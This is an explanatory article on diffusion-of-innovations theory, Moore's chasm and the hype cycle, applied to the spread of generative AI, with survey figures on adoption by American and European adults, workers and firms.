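# Technology adoption curves and generative AI: who has adopted it, and why vendors' market shares change so quickly

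## Generative AI products and the adoption curve

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. It became a mass-market product after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and many smaller companies soon offered similar products. Researchers and journalists usually describe the spread of such technologies using the diffusion of innovations, a model that the American sociologist Everett Rogers set out in a 1962 book of that name. In the model, adoption of a new idea or product follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few people adopt it first, many follow quickly, and the rest adopt it slowly. Rogers sorted adopters into five groups, from innovators to laggards, and popular accounts of who uses AI often borrow his labels.

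### Products, category and brands

Generative AI products fall into four broad types. The best known is the chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, a website or phone app that answers typed or spoken requests. Most chatbots have a free version and a monthly subscription that allows heavier use and includes stronger models. A second type adds generative AI to software that people already have. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, drafts documents and summarises meetings inside the company's office programs, and Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, points to it as a sign of how far generative AI has reached into companies. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read a programmer's files, change them and run the tests with little supervision. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2025), in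 *AI Is Crossing the Chasm*, ranked software development as the largest use of AI, worth around $10 billion a year in August 2025. Finally, vendors sell developers direct access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Customers pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes.

These products make up a category, and each vendor's product is a brand within it. Suppose an office worker who uses ChatGPT every day switches to Gemini. The number of people using generative AI stays the same, but OpenAI's share of them falls. If she keeps ChatGPT and adds Gemini, which economists call multi-homing, that number again stays the same, and the effect on market share depends on whether one counts users, visits or money. Adoption of the category drops only if she stops using generative AI altogether. APIs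 make these changes harder to track, since an airline's customer-service bot may switch from one vendor's model to another's within a month without passengers noticing.

Rogers's model is about the category. The study that shaped it shows this rather well, although it concerned corn.

### Hybrid corn in Iowa

Hybrid seed corn left its experimental stage around 1927, and practically every Iowa farmer was using it a little over ten years later, according to Ryan and Gross in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*. Bryce Ryan was a sociologist at Iowa State, and Neal Gross was his research assistant. Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* names the two communities as Scranton and Grand Junction. Rogers (1983) gives the fullest retelling in the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*. In 1941 Ryan and Gross interviewed 259 farmers and asked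 each one when and how he had adopted the new seed.

All but two of the farmers had adopted the seed. It went on sale in 1928, and five years later only 10% of them had adopted it. Three years after that the figure was 40%, and then adoption slowed as fewer farmers remained to convert. The cumulative total, plotted by year, forms an S-shaped curve. The earliest adopters had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling than the others, and they made more trips to Des Moines, the state's largest city. Most farmers first heard of the seed from a salesman, but neighbours more often persuaded them to adopt it.

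The delay is striking given how good the product was. Hybrid corn yielded about 20% more per acre and stood up better to drought, yet the average farmer waited about nine years between first hearing of it and adopting it. Even then he usually began with a small trial plot, and took three or four more years to plant his whole acreage. (All these dates rest on what farmers remembered in 1941, some of them looking back more than a decade.)

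The history of hybrid corn is relevant to AI because farmers could change seed companies every year without giving up the crop. Hybrid seed lost its vigour after one generation, so farmers who had always saved seed from their best plants had to buy new seed every spring. The adoption curve would look the same whether every farmer stayed with one company or all of them switched every year.

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, Rogers reasons, because people adopt mostly when others tell them about their experience. The pace then depends on the number of users multiplied by the number of non-users. In a town of 1,000 with 10 users, that is 10 × 990, or 9,900. With 500 users it is 500 × 500, or 250,000, about 25 times as large. With 990 users it is back to 9,900. Growth is therefore slow at first, when few people can spread the word, and slow again at the end, when few are left to hear it, much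 as in an epidemic. Rogers puts the critical stretch between about 10% and 20 or 25% of the population, after which he thinks the spread is probably impossible to stop. Frank Bass's later formula adds outside influence, such as advertising, to word of mouth.

### How people decide

Rogers divides a person's decision about an innovation into five stages. The person learns that the innovation exists and how it works (knowledge), forms a view of it (persuasion), chooses to adopt or reject it (decision), puts it to use (implementation), and looks for reassurance that the choice was right (confirmation). At the last stage people may change their minds and stop, which Rogers calls discontinuance. He defines adoption as a decision to make full use of an innovation as the best option available. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back has not adopted it in this sense, but would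 still count as a user in a survey based on the question "Have you ever used AI?"

Rogers also distinguishes decisions by who makes them. A person may choose alone, a group may choose by consensus, or a few people with authority may choose for everyone. He observes that authority decisions tend to be the fastest, but that people often get round them. In a contingent decision, one choice has to come before another. A professor, for example, can only decide to use a word processor once the department has bought some. Office AI should work the same way, with the company buying a licence and the employee then deciding whether to use the program, but employees often start using AI first. Nielsen cites a study by the Boston Consulting Group in which over half of employees said they would use AI tools without authorisation, and he describes workers who do company tasks on personal accounts without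 telling anyone. A survey of firms and a survey of their staff can thus give quite different results for the same workplace.

### Five attributes that speed adoption

According to Rogers, how fast an innovation spreads depends on how potential adopters perceive five attributes. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, past experience and needs. Complexity is how hard it seems to understand and use, and is the only one of the five that slows adoption as it increases. Trialability is how easily people can experiment with it on a small scale, and observability is how visible its results are to others.

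Generative AI's relative advantage is high for everyday writing and looking things up, but falls as mistakes become more serious. Nielsen reports that 66% of American physicians used some AI, but only 12% used it to help with diagnosis. He also notes that uses that need only an app, such as chatbots and image generators, spread quickly, while uses that need special hardware lagged.

Compatibility is high for individuals, who type or speak ordinary language into a device they already own, and higher still when the assistant appears inside a familiar word processor. Companies have a harder time because old systems and disordered data get in the way. Compatibility also depends on values. Nielsen suggests that a tradition of perfectionism made Japanese firms wary of a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, but he does not test this conjecture.

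Chatbots are among the simplest software to start using, but using them well requires learning what to ask and which answers to distrust. Agents that act on their own are even more complex, since someone must decide how much freedom to give them.

Generative AI does best on trialability. An Iowa farmer who wanted to test hybrid corn had to buy seed, set aside a plot and wait for the harvest. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free in a minute and loses little if the answer is poor. Companies are again the exception, because a meaningful trial there may first need a security review and a connection to internal data.

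Observability is the weakest of the five. Farmers could see a neighbour's corn in the field, but an email written by a chatbot looks like any other email, and an employee who hides her use of AI also hides its benefits. People do share AI pictures and amusing conversations, which helps, but this probably makes novelties more visible than the routine uses that save time.

The ratings suggest fast adoption by individuals and slower adoption by organisations. They are weaker evidence than they may seem, because everyone who rates generative AI today already knows that it spread quickly. Tornatzky and Klein's review of 75 studies, which Rogers cites, found the strongest support for relative advantage, compatibility and complexity, and less for trialability and observability. Generative AI therefore scores best on one of the two attributes with weaker support. Free trials also make it as easy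 to try a rival chatbot as to start with the first one, which Rogers's theory does not address because it concerns the category as a whole.

### How Rogers made the adopter groups

Rogers defines the five groups by when people adopt relative to the average. If the running total of adopters forms an S-curve, the number of new adopters in each period forms a bell curve, which Rogers takes to be close to a normal curve. Its mean is the average adoption date, and its standard deviation measures how widely the dates spread around that average. Rogers divides the curve at the mean, at one and two standard deviations before it, and at one standard deviation after it. In a normal curve, about 2.3% of the area lies before the earliest cut and about 15.9% before the next. After rounding, the boundaries fall at 2.5%, 16%, 50% and 84% of everyone who will ever adopt.

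*Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models* (Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava, 1990) examined 834 people who bought personal computers between 1978 and 1988, and found a mean adoption time of 6.1 years with a standard deviation of 2.48 years. On those figures, innovators bought before year 1.1, early adopters between years 1.1 and 3.6, the early majority between years 3.6 and 6.1, the late majority between years 6.1 and 8.6, and laggards after that.

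Mahajan and colleagues doubted that each adopter group should make up the same share of adopters for every product. They pointed out that Rogers gives no reason why innovators should always be 2.5%. When they recalculated the groups with Bass's formula for 11 household products, from steam irons to refrigerators, the shares varied by product.

| Group | When they adopt | Share under Rogers's cuts | Running total | Share across 11 products (Mahajan and colleagues) |
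|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than two standard deviations before the mean | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Early adopters | Between two and one before the mean | 13.5% | 16% | 9.5–20.0% |
| Early majority | From one before up to the mean | 34% | 50% | 29.1–32.1% |
| Late majority | From the mean to one after | 34% | 84% | 29.1–32.1% |
| Laggards | More than one after the mean | 16% | 100% | 21.4–23.5% |

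The groups therefore exist by definition. Every innovation that finishes spreading has a first 2.5% and a last 16% of adopters, so finding "early adopters" of AI doesn't confirm the theory. Research can test whether people in the groups differ in ways that matter, and whether adoption dates form a bell curve. People can also fall into different groups for different innovations, as University of Wisconsin Extension notes. Schirtzinger, a consultant to technology companies, mentions a neighbour who was early to electric cars but refused the COVID vaccine.

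The other consequence is that nobody can assign a person to a group until the total number of eventual adopters is known, because the percentages are shares of that total. Ryan and Gross could draw their whole curve because the spread was over by 1941. In a country where 30% of adults use a chatbot every month, the newest users belong to the early majority if all adults will eventually do so. If only 60% ever will, the country is already halfway, and the next user will be the first of the late majority. If only 33% ever will, the newest users are laggards.

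Where AI tools fall on the adoption curve also depends on who counts as a user. Nielsen estimated in 2025 that 1.8 billion people had ever used AI tools and that around 600 million used them daily. With an arbitrary ceiling of five billion people, the first figure is 36%, in the early majority, and the second is 12%, among the early adopters. Rogers acknowledged that incomplete adoption was a problem for his method. He proposed combining many innovations into one score for how early each person tends to adopt. This score helps to compare people but cannot show where a product is on its curve while adoption is incomplete.

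### Moore's chasm and Rogers's reply

In 1991 the marketing consultant Geoffrey Moore published *Crossing the Chasm*, a book for companies that sell new technology to businesses. He kept the adoption curve's five groups and claimed that a gap separates the early adopters from the early majority, at roughly 16% adoption, and that many promising products never cross it.

Moore's explanation is that the two groups want different things from a purchase. In his account, early adopters are visionaries who hope a radical break with the past will put them ahead of competitors, and they tolerate bugs and missing parts in return. The early majority are pragmatists who want a modest improvement on what they already do, with support, from a vendor that looks like the market leader. They ask for references before spending much, and a visionary's enthusiasm does little to reassure them. They also expect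 what Moore calls the whole product, meaning the technology plus the training, integration and other extras that make it useful. A company that has grown by pleasing visionaries may find that its sales methods, and even its features, put pragmatists off.

Rogers rejected Moore's idea of a gap between the early groups of adopters and the later ones. In the fifth edition of his book, he wrote that earlier studies gave it "no support", in a passage that Legal Evolution's *Crossing the Chasm and the Hype Cycle, Part III* (2017) reproduces. He considered innovativeness, properly measured, a continuous variable without sharp breaks, though Schirtzinger's *Chasm Crossing Confusion* quotes him as allowing that neighbouring groups differ in important ways. The 1983 edition already says that the innovativeness continuum has no pronounced breaks. Moore's gap also sits in the middle of the stretch between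 10% and 25% adoption where, according to Rogers, the curve takes off.

The personal computer data from Mahajan and colleagues offer a partial test of the chasm, though they were not collected to test Moore, whose book came out a year later. If a chasm existed, early adopters and the early majority should differ clearly. On most measures they hardly differed, and the larger gaps came after the early majority. In both groups 67% took part in buying computers for their organisation, against 56% of the late majority and 47% of laggards. Some 44% of early adopters and 41% of the early majority often advised others on brands, compared with 26% and 10% in the later groups. Early adopters did read more computer magazines than the early majority (4.3 titles against 3.8). But everyone in the sample subscribed to a computer magazine, so the data are weak evidence about cautious buyers in general.

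*Profiling Technology Diffusion Categories*, by Taylor, Moore (a different Moore) and Amonsen (1994), tested Moore's buyer profiles more directly. Working for Hewlett-Packard, the researchers ran seven focus groups with 57 people from small businesses and sorted them by which generation of the company's laser printers they had bought, counting owners of older kinds of printer as laggards. Attitude to risk and the importance of computers to the business, the psychological side of Moore's scheme, predicted the correct group for 56% of participants, while print quality, productivity and price did so for 72%. The study was small and exploratory, and it did not look for a gap in the curve, but it suggests that what a printer did for people was a better guide to when they bought it than what sort of people they were.

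One weakness in Rogers's reply is that diffusion researchers have mostly studied innovations that succeeded, which Rogers himself criticised as pro-innovation bias. Researchers rarely study products that stalled at 10% adoption and disappeared, so smooth curves from successful products are poor evidence that others did not fall into a gap. Even if people vary continuously, as Rogers says, a company could still run out of money once it has sold to the easiest customers.

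Schirtzinger defends the chasm concept but applies it narrowly. He read the 250 most-visited web pages about it and judged that 90% contained at least one error. In his view, the chasm applies to individual applications of costly or risky products that demand new learning, never to a whole technology or a cheap consumer product. By that rule, a free chatbot has no chasm to cross, but a coding agent or a company-wide assistant might. By the same rule, a headline announcing that "AI" has become mainstream is a misreading.

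### The scheme applied to AI

Nielsen's essay, the most detailed attempt to apply Moore to AI, treats AI as several markets. In his view, chatbots, product research, marketing and software development had crossed the chasm by August 2025, as had large firms, China, the United States, India and the Gulf states. Logistics, self-driving cars, agents that act for consumers, small firms, Europe and Japan had not. Following Moore, he attributes the delays mainly to the lack of a whole product, which customers have to assemble themselves from custom projects. He expected most of the remaining uses to cross in 2026 or 2027.

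Nielsen's sorting is loose. The technology sector and banking appear on both of his lists, and he places India across the chasm although he reports low use among its general public. He lists Denmark under "laggards" with 28% of its firms using AI, but if all Danish firms eventually use it, 28% is well into the early majority, which starts at 16%. Nielsen seems to be using "laggard" in its everyday sense of being behind others, which ranks countries but shows little about where each one stands on its own curve.

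The payments-news company PYMNTS made a similar claim about American consumers in *The AI On-Ramp* (2026). The report draws on five monthly surveys, the last of them with 3,288 adults, and concludes that the market is past the early-adopter phase and entering the early majority. Its own figures are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. In February 2026, about 70% of Generation Z and a third of baby boomers and older people used AI. If at least a third of each generation in between also used it, then over a third of adults were users. For a third of adults to be only 16% of eventual adopters, there would have to be more than twice as many eventual adopters as adults. The claim could hold under a stricter threshold, such as heavy use (only 2.2% of the oldest group qualified as "power users"), but the report does not tie it to one.

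A companion article, PYMNTS's *A 1960s Farming Study Saw the AI Boom Coming*, goes further, claiming that AI use is following the same S-shaped curve as Iowa's corn. Five months of surveys is far too short a period to show an S-curve, and the trends in the report concern which tasks existing users perform. The article also credits the Iowa study to Rogers and likens non-users over 60 to his laggards. In Rogers's scheme, laggards eventually adopt, but someone who has not yet tried AI may turn out to belong to the late majority or may never adopt it.

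Others have replaced Rogers's curve with a different one. Truong used the hype cycle from the consultancy Gartner, in which a technology passes from a first trigger through a peak of inflated expectations and a trough of disillusionment to a gradual recovery and a plateau. Truong looked for these stages in generative AI by scoring the sentiment of Twitter posts over time. Because this curve tracks sentiment, it can fall while the number of users rises.

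PYMNTS also claims that habits formed during the early-majority phase "tend to be durable", so whichever product people associate with their first everyday tasks has the best chance of keeping them, as Google did with search. In the same surveys, the average active AI user used 2.69 platforms, and the heaviest users almost four.

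## Surveys of people and firms

Surveys are the usual way to measure how many people use generative AI of any brand. The most detailed US data come from the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming added questions about generative AI to it in 2024.

### The Real-Time Population Survey

The RPS started in 2020 as a fast survey modeled on the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government survey behind the official unemployment rate. It repeats many CPS questions about jobs and pay word for word, so the economists can check their results against a much larger sample. After a pilot in June 2024, they put the AI questions to about 10,000 people in August and November. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports the results. The economists have since surveyed about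 5,000 people every quarter.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses respondents from a panel of about 15 million people who have signed up with the survey company Qualtrics. Respondents earn roughly $1.65 to $2.75 per survey. The panel is not a random sample of Americans, so Qualtrics invites people in proportions that match the population by sex, age, education, income, region and a few other traits. The economists then weight the answers to remove the remaining differences. People aged 18 to 24 made up 11.7% of the 2024 respondents but 15% of the population, so their answers count slightly more. The economists exclude anyone who finishes in less than half the usual time.

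The AI questions begin by defining generative AI as software that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Employed people then answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and a similar one about use outside the job. Anyone who says yes to either counts as a user. The wording copies a question about computers that the CPS first asked in 1984, which allows a historical comparison. Because "do you use" sets no minimum, respondents decide for themselves how much use counts. Follow-up questions cover the previous week.

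In the two 2024 waves, 39.6% of respondents were users by this definition. That total includes 9.2% who had used generative AI every day of the previous week, 23.1% who had used it on some days and 7.3% who had not used it that week. Among people with jobs, 26.5% used it for work. The economists repeated the questions in December 2024 through a different survey company and got almost the same total, 40.7%.

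Later versions of the same paper put the 2024 figure at 45% because of the order of the questions. Until August 2025 the survey first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and those who said no skipped the rest. That month the economists randomly assigned respondents to the old order or to a new one, which asked about use straight away and offered "never heard of it" only as a reason for not using it. According to the appendix to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, 79.6% of respondents had heard of generative AI under the old order and 88.4% under the new one. Among those who had heard of it, the share of users was about the same in both groups, so the old opening question had been screening out users as well as non-users. The economists suspect that some people denied having heard of it because they correctly guessed that this would shorten the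 survey.

Multiplying the old 39.6% by the ratio of the two awareness rates gives 44%, so the experiment explains nearly all of the change. The economists gave users in the 2024 waves more weight to match, and the October 2025 version changed "nearly 40%" to 45%. The old number is still in circulation. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?*, for example, cites 39.6%. Comparing that number with a 2026 figure overstates growth by about five points.

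The corrected series below comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and a companion table, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

| Wave | Any use, adults 18–64 | Use for work, employed adults 18–64 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| May 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
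| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

*The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) first reported the August 2025 figure as 54.6%. The share of people reporting any use rose by 17 points in 21 months, or about 10 points a year, and the rise has not slowed. Changes over a single quarter are less informative because, with 5,000 respondents, chance alone can shift the difference between two waves by about two points either way. The rises of 1.4 points in autumn 2025 and 3.9 points in spring 2026 may therefore reflect much the same underlying pace.

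Weights can correct for age or income but not for an interest in technology, and people who take paid surveys online may be keener on software than their neighbours. The economists' main defence was a comparison with a survey by the Pew Research Center, which drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024 Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, against 29% in the RPS. However, the RPS interviews took place six to nine months later, when use was growing, and the later correction for question order raised the RPS figure for ChatGPT by about four points. The two results are still close enough to rule out a gross error, but the match is less exact than it was before the correction.

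### Personal computers, the internet and the starting year

The paper's best-known claim is that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet had at the same age. Bick and colleagues count each technology's age from its first mass-market product. They date computers from the IBM PC's release in August 1981, the internet from April 1995, when the US government's research network gave way to commercial traffic, and generative AI from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

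Counted this way, 25% of American workers used a computer for their jobs in 1984, in year three, and about 27% used generative AI at work in 2024, in year two. The gap was far larger outside work, where 34% used generative AI, compared with 5% who had used a computer at home. Internet use rose from 20% of the population in year two to 60% in year seven, while generative AI use was at about 40% in year two, before the correction. The correction widened the gap at work. The October 2025 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* still describes generative AI as spreading at work "as fast as" the PC, but the journal version describes it as spreading faster. By May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, generative AI use in the RPS had reached a level that took the internet about seven years.

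The result depends on the starting years. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and the economists acknowledge in a footnote that counting from then would make 1984 the PC's seventh year and its spread even slower. Starting in 1981 is defensible because the IBM PC was the first to sell more than a million units, and the later date makes the PC's spread look faster. The economists also disclose in the footnote that they chose their dates partly from ChatGPT's answers to a question about them. Generative AI's starting date is just as debatable, because OpenAI had been selling developers access to an earlier model, GPT-3, for two years before ChatGPT. Counting from 2020 puts the 2024 surveys in year four. A straight line between the internet's figures for years two and seven gives about 36% for year four, so generative AI, at 45%, is still ahead but by less.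 At work, generative AI's roughly 32% in year four is too close to the PC's 25% in year three to tell which spread faster.

What people had to buy matters more than the choice of dates. A computer in 1984 was expensive, and getting online in 1996 took a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT was free to try and ran on devices most adults already owned, an extreme case of what Rogers called trialability. Bick and colleagues accept that equal adoption rates therefore need not mean equal benefits. The comparison shows how quickly people take up a free program, and it would be surprising if they took up an expensive machine faster.

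The same problem is worse in *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026), by the polling company Verasight. Verasight describes AI as spreading about twice as fast as television and four times as fast as mobile phones, but it compares the share of adults who used an AI tool in the past month with the share who owned a television set. It also counts two years of growth for AI, although its interviews ran from December 2025 to January 2026, three years after ChatGPT's release.

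### Why surveys of adults disagree

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks several surveys and puts adoption at 62% in May 2026. That figure comes from the RPS, so it does not independently confirm the RPS. Other surveys give noticeably different estimates.

| Survey | Date | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
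| RPS | February 2026 | Adults 18–64 | Uses generative AI | 58% |
| RPS | May 2026 | Adults 18–64 | Uses generative AI | 62% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | All adults | Uses AI chatbots | 49% |
| Verasight | December 2025 – January 2026 | All adults | Used AI tools in the past month | 64% |
| Verasight | December 2025 – January 2026 | All adults | Asked a chatbot a question in the past month | 60% |

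Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts use at 49%, based on a survey of 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. That is up from roughly a third in 2024, according to The Next Web (2026), so both Pew and the RPS show use rising. Pew's figure is nine points lower than the figure from the RPS wave of the same month, mostly because the RPS leaves out people aged 65 and over, who are a little more than a fifth of American adults. If 58% of younger adults use generative AI, and about a third of older ones do, as PYMNTS found for baby boomers and their elders that month, the figure for all adults is between 52% and 53%. The remaining three or four points have other causes.

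Some of the remaining difference probably comes from wording, since Pew asked about chatbots and the RPS about generative AI of every kind. The product a survey names makes a large difference. Southern (2026) pointed out in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* that 60% of the adults in Pew's survey read AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places above its search results. So at least one adult in ten reads text from generative AI but does not use a chatbot. Whether these people have adopted generative AI depends on the definition of adoption, since they didn't choose it and therefore, in Rogers's terms, made no decision.

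Verasight's figure for chatbot use in the past month is 60%, 11 points above Pew's from a few weeks earlier. Part of the gap comes from the questions, since Verasight asks about the past month and Pew asks whether people use chatbots. Someone who asked ChatGPT one question over Christmas would count in the first poll but might reasonably say no in the second. Age cannot explain the gap, because Verasight's sample includes older people too. Verasight reports that the average across several polls, including Gallup's, is 65% for monthly use, so its own figure is ordinary.

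Survey estimates of use at work differ more. The Federal Reserve's annual household survey found in October 2025 that one worker in four had used generative AI on the job, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The RPS figure a month later was 41%. Ipsos, which runs the Federal Reserve's survey, recruits its panel at randomly chosen addresses, whereas RPS respondents volunteered online. The 16-point gap is large enough to renew the concern that people who volunteer for online surveys are unusually likely to use AI, though differences in the questions may account for some of it. Until someone asks both panels the same questions, a fair reading is that between a quarter and two-fifths of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in late 2025.

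Surveys differ on whether use of AI at work is rising. Stanford reports that Gallup and the RPS show it still rising, towards 50%, while a survey by the economist Jonathan Hartley and colleagues shows it falling. The evidence for a rise is stronger. A single fall means little, and the RPS also had one, from 33.3% to 31.0%, in late 2024. Its figure has risen in all six waves since, by 14 points in total, which is far more than chance would produce, and Gallup uses a separate sample. If the drop in Hartley's survey persists, one possible explanation is that people tried AI at work and gave it up, which Rogers called discontinuance. A survey of new people each time cannot detect this directly, because it shows only the net effect of people starting and stopping, so use can rise even while many people quit.

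### Early and late users

The RPS borrowed its question from the CPS, so Bick and colleagues could also compare who used generative AI at work in 2024 with who used a computer at work in 1984. The 2024 figures predate the correction, so the levels are somewhat low.

| Group | Generative AI at work, 2024 | Computer at work, 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a bachelor's degree | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Bachelor's degree | 36.2% | 42.5% |
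| Graduate degree | 41.1% | 42.3% |
| Age 18–29 | 28.7% | 24.8% |
| Age 30–39 | 31.0% | 29.5% |
| Age 40–49 | 30.5% | 24.6% |
| Age 50–64 | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Men | 29.1% | 21.6% |
| Women | 23.5% | 29.6% |

Education made the largest difference to the adoption of both computers in 1984 and generative AI, as it had among Iowa farmers. Age mattered less than popular accounts suggest. Workers in their forties used generative AI as much as those in their twenties, and use dropped only after 50. Women led in computer use in 1984 because so many secretaries were women and secretaries got computers early. Men lead in generative AI use, and this reversal has more to do with which jobs men and women held than with general attitudes to technology.

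Use differed even more by occupation. In the first results, from August 2024, about half of managers and of people in computing and mathematical jobs used generative AI at work, compared with 22% of blue-collar workers, according to NBER's summary, *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). In Bick and colleagues' series, the share of managers using it rose from 50% in May 2025 to 72% a year later, and the share in professional, scientific and technical services rose from 52% to 70%. The share of all workers rose only from 35% to 45% over the same period.

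Some industries that started behind are catching up. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) found that work use grew fastest in manufacturing over the year to November 2025. It rose by 14.5 points, or 58%, from about 25% to about 40%, but was still well behind finance and professional services, which were both above 60%. Figures for the smallest groups vary too much between survey waves to show which groups are following others. Among personal care and service workers, use went from 22% to 37% and back to 21% in three successive waves, a swing too large to reflect real changes in use.

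Bick and colleagues pooled four survey waves, covering nearly 14,000 workers, to measure generative AI use in individual occupations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a short version of their paper, reports rates ranging from 87% of computer and information research scientists down to 8% of receptionists and 5% of animal caretakers. The rate was 49% among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, roughly twice what researchers had predicted from the job's tasks, and 17% among medical secretaries, compared with a prediction of 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes probably limit use among the secretaries. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but the share reaches half for fewer than 3% of individual job tasks.

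Even among people with the same job, some use AI and most do not. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference in how many tasks people use it for. Experience explains more. People who had used generative AI for at least six months applied it to more of their work, and people whose jobs suit it were also more likely to use it at home. Bick and colleagues interpret this as the result of a one-time effort to learn the technology. Curious people may also both start earlier and use AI for more tasks. The data are not enough to fully separate these explanations, although outside influences on use at work also predicted use at home.

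Young adults are the group most likely to use AI, but their attitudes don't fit Moore's portrait of early buyers as enthusiasts. In *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, McClain (2026) reports Pew data showing that they are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves. Verasight found that 28% of adults under 30 strongly agreed that the rise of AI made them anxious, more than in any other age group. Many early users of generative AI evidently took it up because it was free and helped with the task in front of them, whatever they thought of the technology.

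### Firms

Surveys of businesses give AI adoption rates from under 20% to nearly 80% for roughly the same months. The lowest come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million firms in rotating groups of about 200,000. At the end of 2025, about 20,000 firms answered each round. According to Allen, about 18% of them were using AI, and more than 20% expected to be using it within six months. Such forecasts have been fairly accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI by the middle of the year, and roughly that share were using it by the end of June.

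The 18% is not comparable with earlier Census figures. From September 2023 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", giving examples such as machine learning and voice recognition. By that measure, adoption rose from just under 6% to just under 10% in the year to September 2025. In November 2025 the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the rate was 17%. Few firms can have adopted AI in those two months, so most of the jump consists of firms that were already using it for marketing, accounts or correspondence and had truthfully answered no to a question about production. Manufacturers' reported rate more than doubled, from about 5% to 12%, which makes sense because they are the firms most likely to take "producing goods" to mean the assembly line.

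At the other extreme is the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to senior executives. In November 2025 it found adoption of 78% for AI and 54% for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These are percentages of employment, so they measure the share of people whose employer uses the technology. Suppose a town has 99 shops with five employees each and one factory with 1,000, and only the factory uses AI. Then 1% of firms have adopted it, but 67% of employees work for an adopter. The real economy is nearly as lopsided. Allen's figures show that firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of American firms and have 56% of the jobs, and the largest firms are the heaviest users of AI.

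The weighting explains only part of the gap. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *Mind the Gap* that without it the 78% falls only to 69%. They point instead to the sample, which heavily over-represents large firms, and to the order of the questions, because executives answer questions about their own use of AI before describing their firm's. An executive who has just reported using ChatGPT is likely to count the company as a user. Wharton (2025) found that 82% of the business leaders it surveyed used generative AI at least weekly. Allen adds that executives may now feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas two or three years earlier they might have been embarrassed to report it.

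The rate among workers, 41% in the RPS for November 2025, falls between the Census and executives' rates. It is higher than the Census rate because a random sample of workers contains many employees of large firms, and lower than the executives' rate because it counts only people who use AI themselves. Workers who use AI without permission could add to the gap with the Census figure, since managers cannot report use they don't know about. Allen doubts that this is still a major cause, given how many executives now report that their firms use AI. About a tenth of Census respondents answer that they do not know.

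On Rogers's cuts, with every firm as the ceiling, 18% would put American business at the start of the early majority. Measured by where people work, 78% would put it near the end of the late majority. The executives themselves seem to think that most of the adopting is over. In surveys of executives in seven countries between May and July 2026, which Stanford summarises, only 4% of firms on balance expected to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. (Payment records, such as those of the corporate-card company Ramp, use a stricter threshold again, counting only firms that pay an AI vendor.)

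### The United States and Europe

Bick and colleagues asked workers in seven countries the RPS questions in early 2026, with about 3,000 respondents in each. In the United States 43% used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across the six European countries, where the share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. The American figure agrees with that from the same winter's RPS wave, which used a different survey company. The gap is wider in hours. Americans spent 5.2% of all working time using generative AI, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times that in Germany, France and Italy. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the American adoption rate rose by 3.6 points, while the rates in Germany, France and Italy rose by about a point at most.

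Differences in the mix of workers and firms account for about 55% of the gap, mainly because Americans more often work in the occupations, industries and large companies where AI use is high in every country. When Bick and colleagues also included whether employers encourage AI use, they could account for nearly all of the gap. This looks like what Rogers called a contingent decision, in which the firm's choice makes the worker's possible. Use was also higher where employers provided AI tools, but not where they provided training. The direction of cause is uncertain, because companies whose staff already use AI have good reason to encourage it, and Bick and colleagues do not claim to have resolved this.

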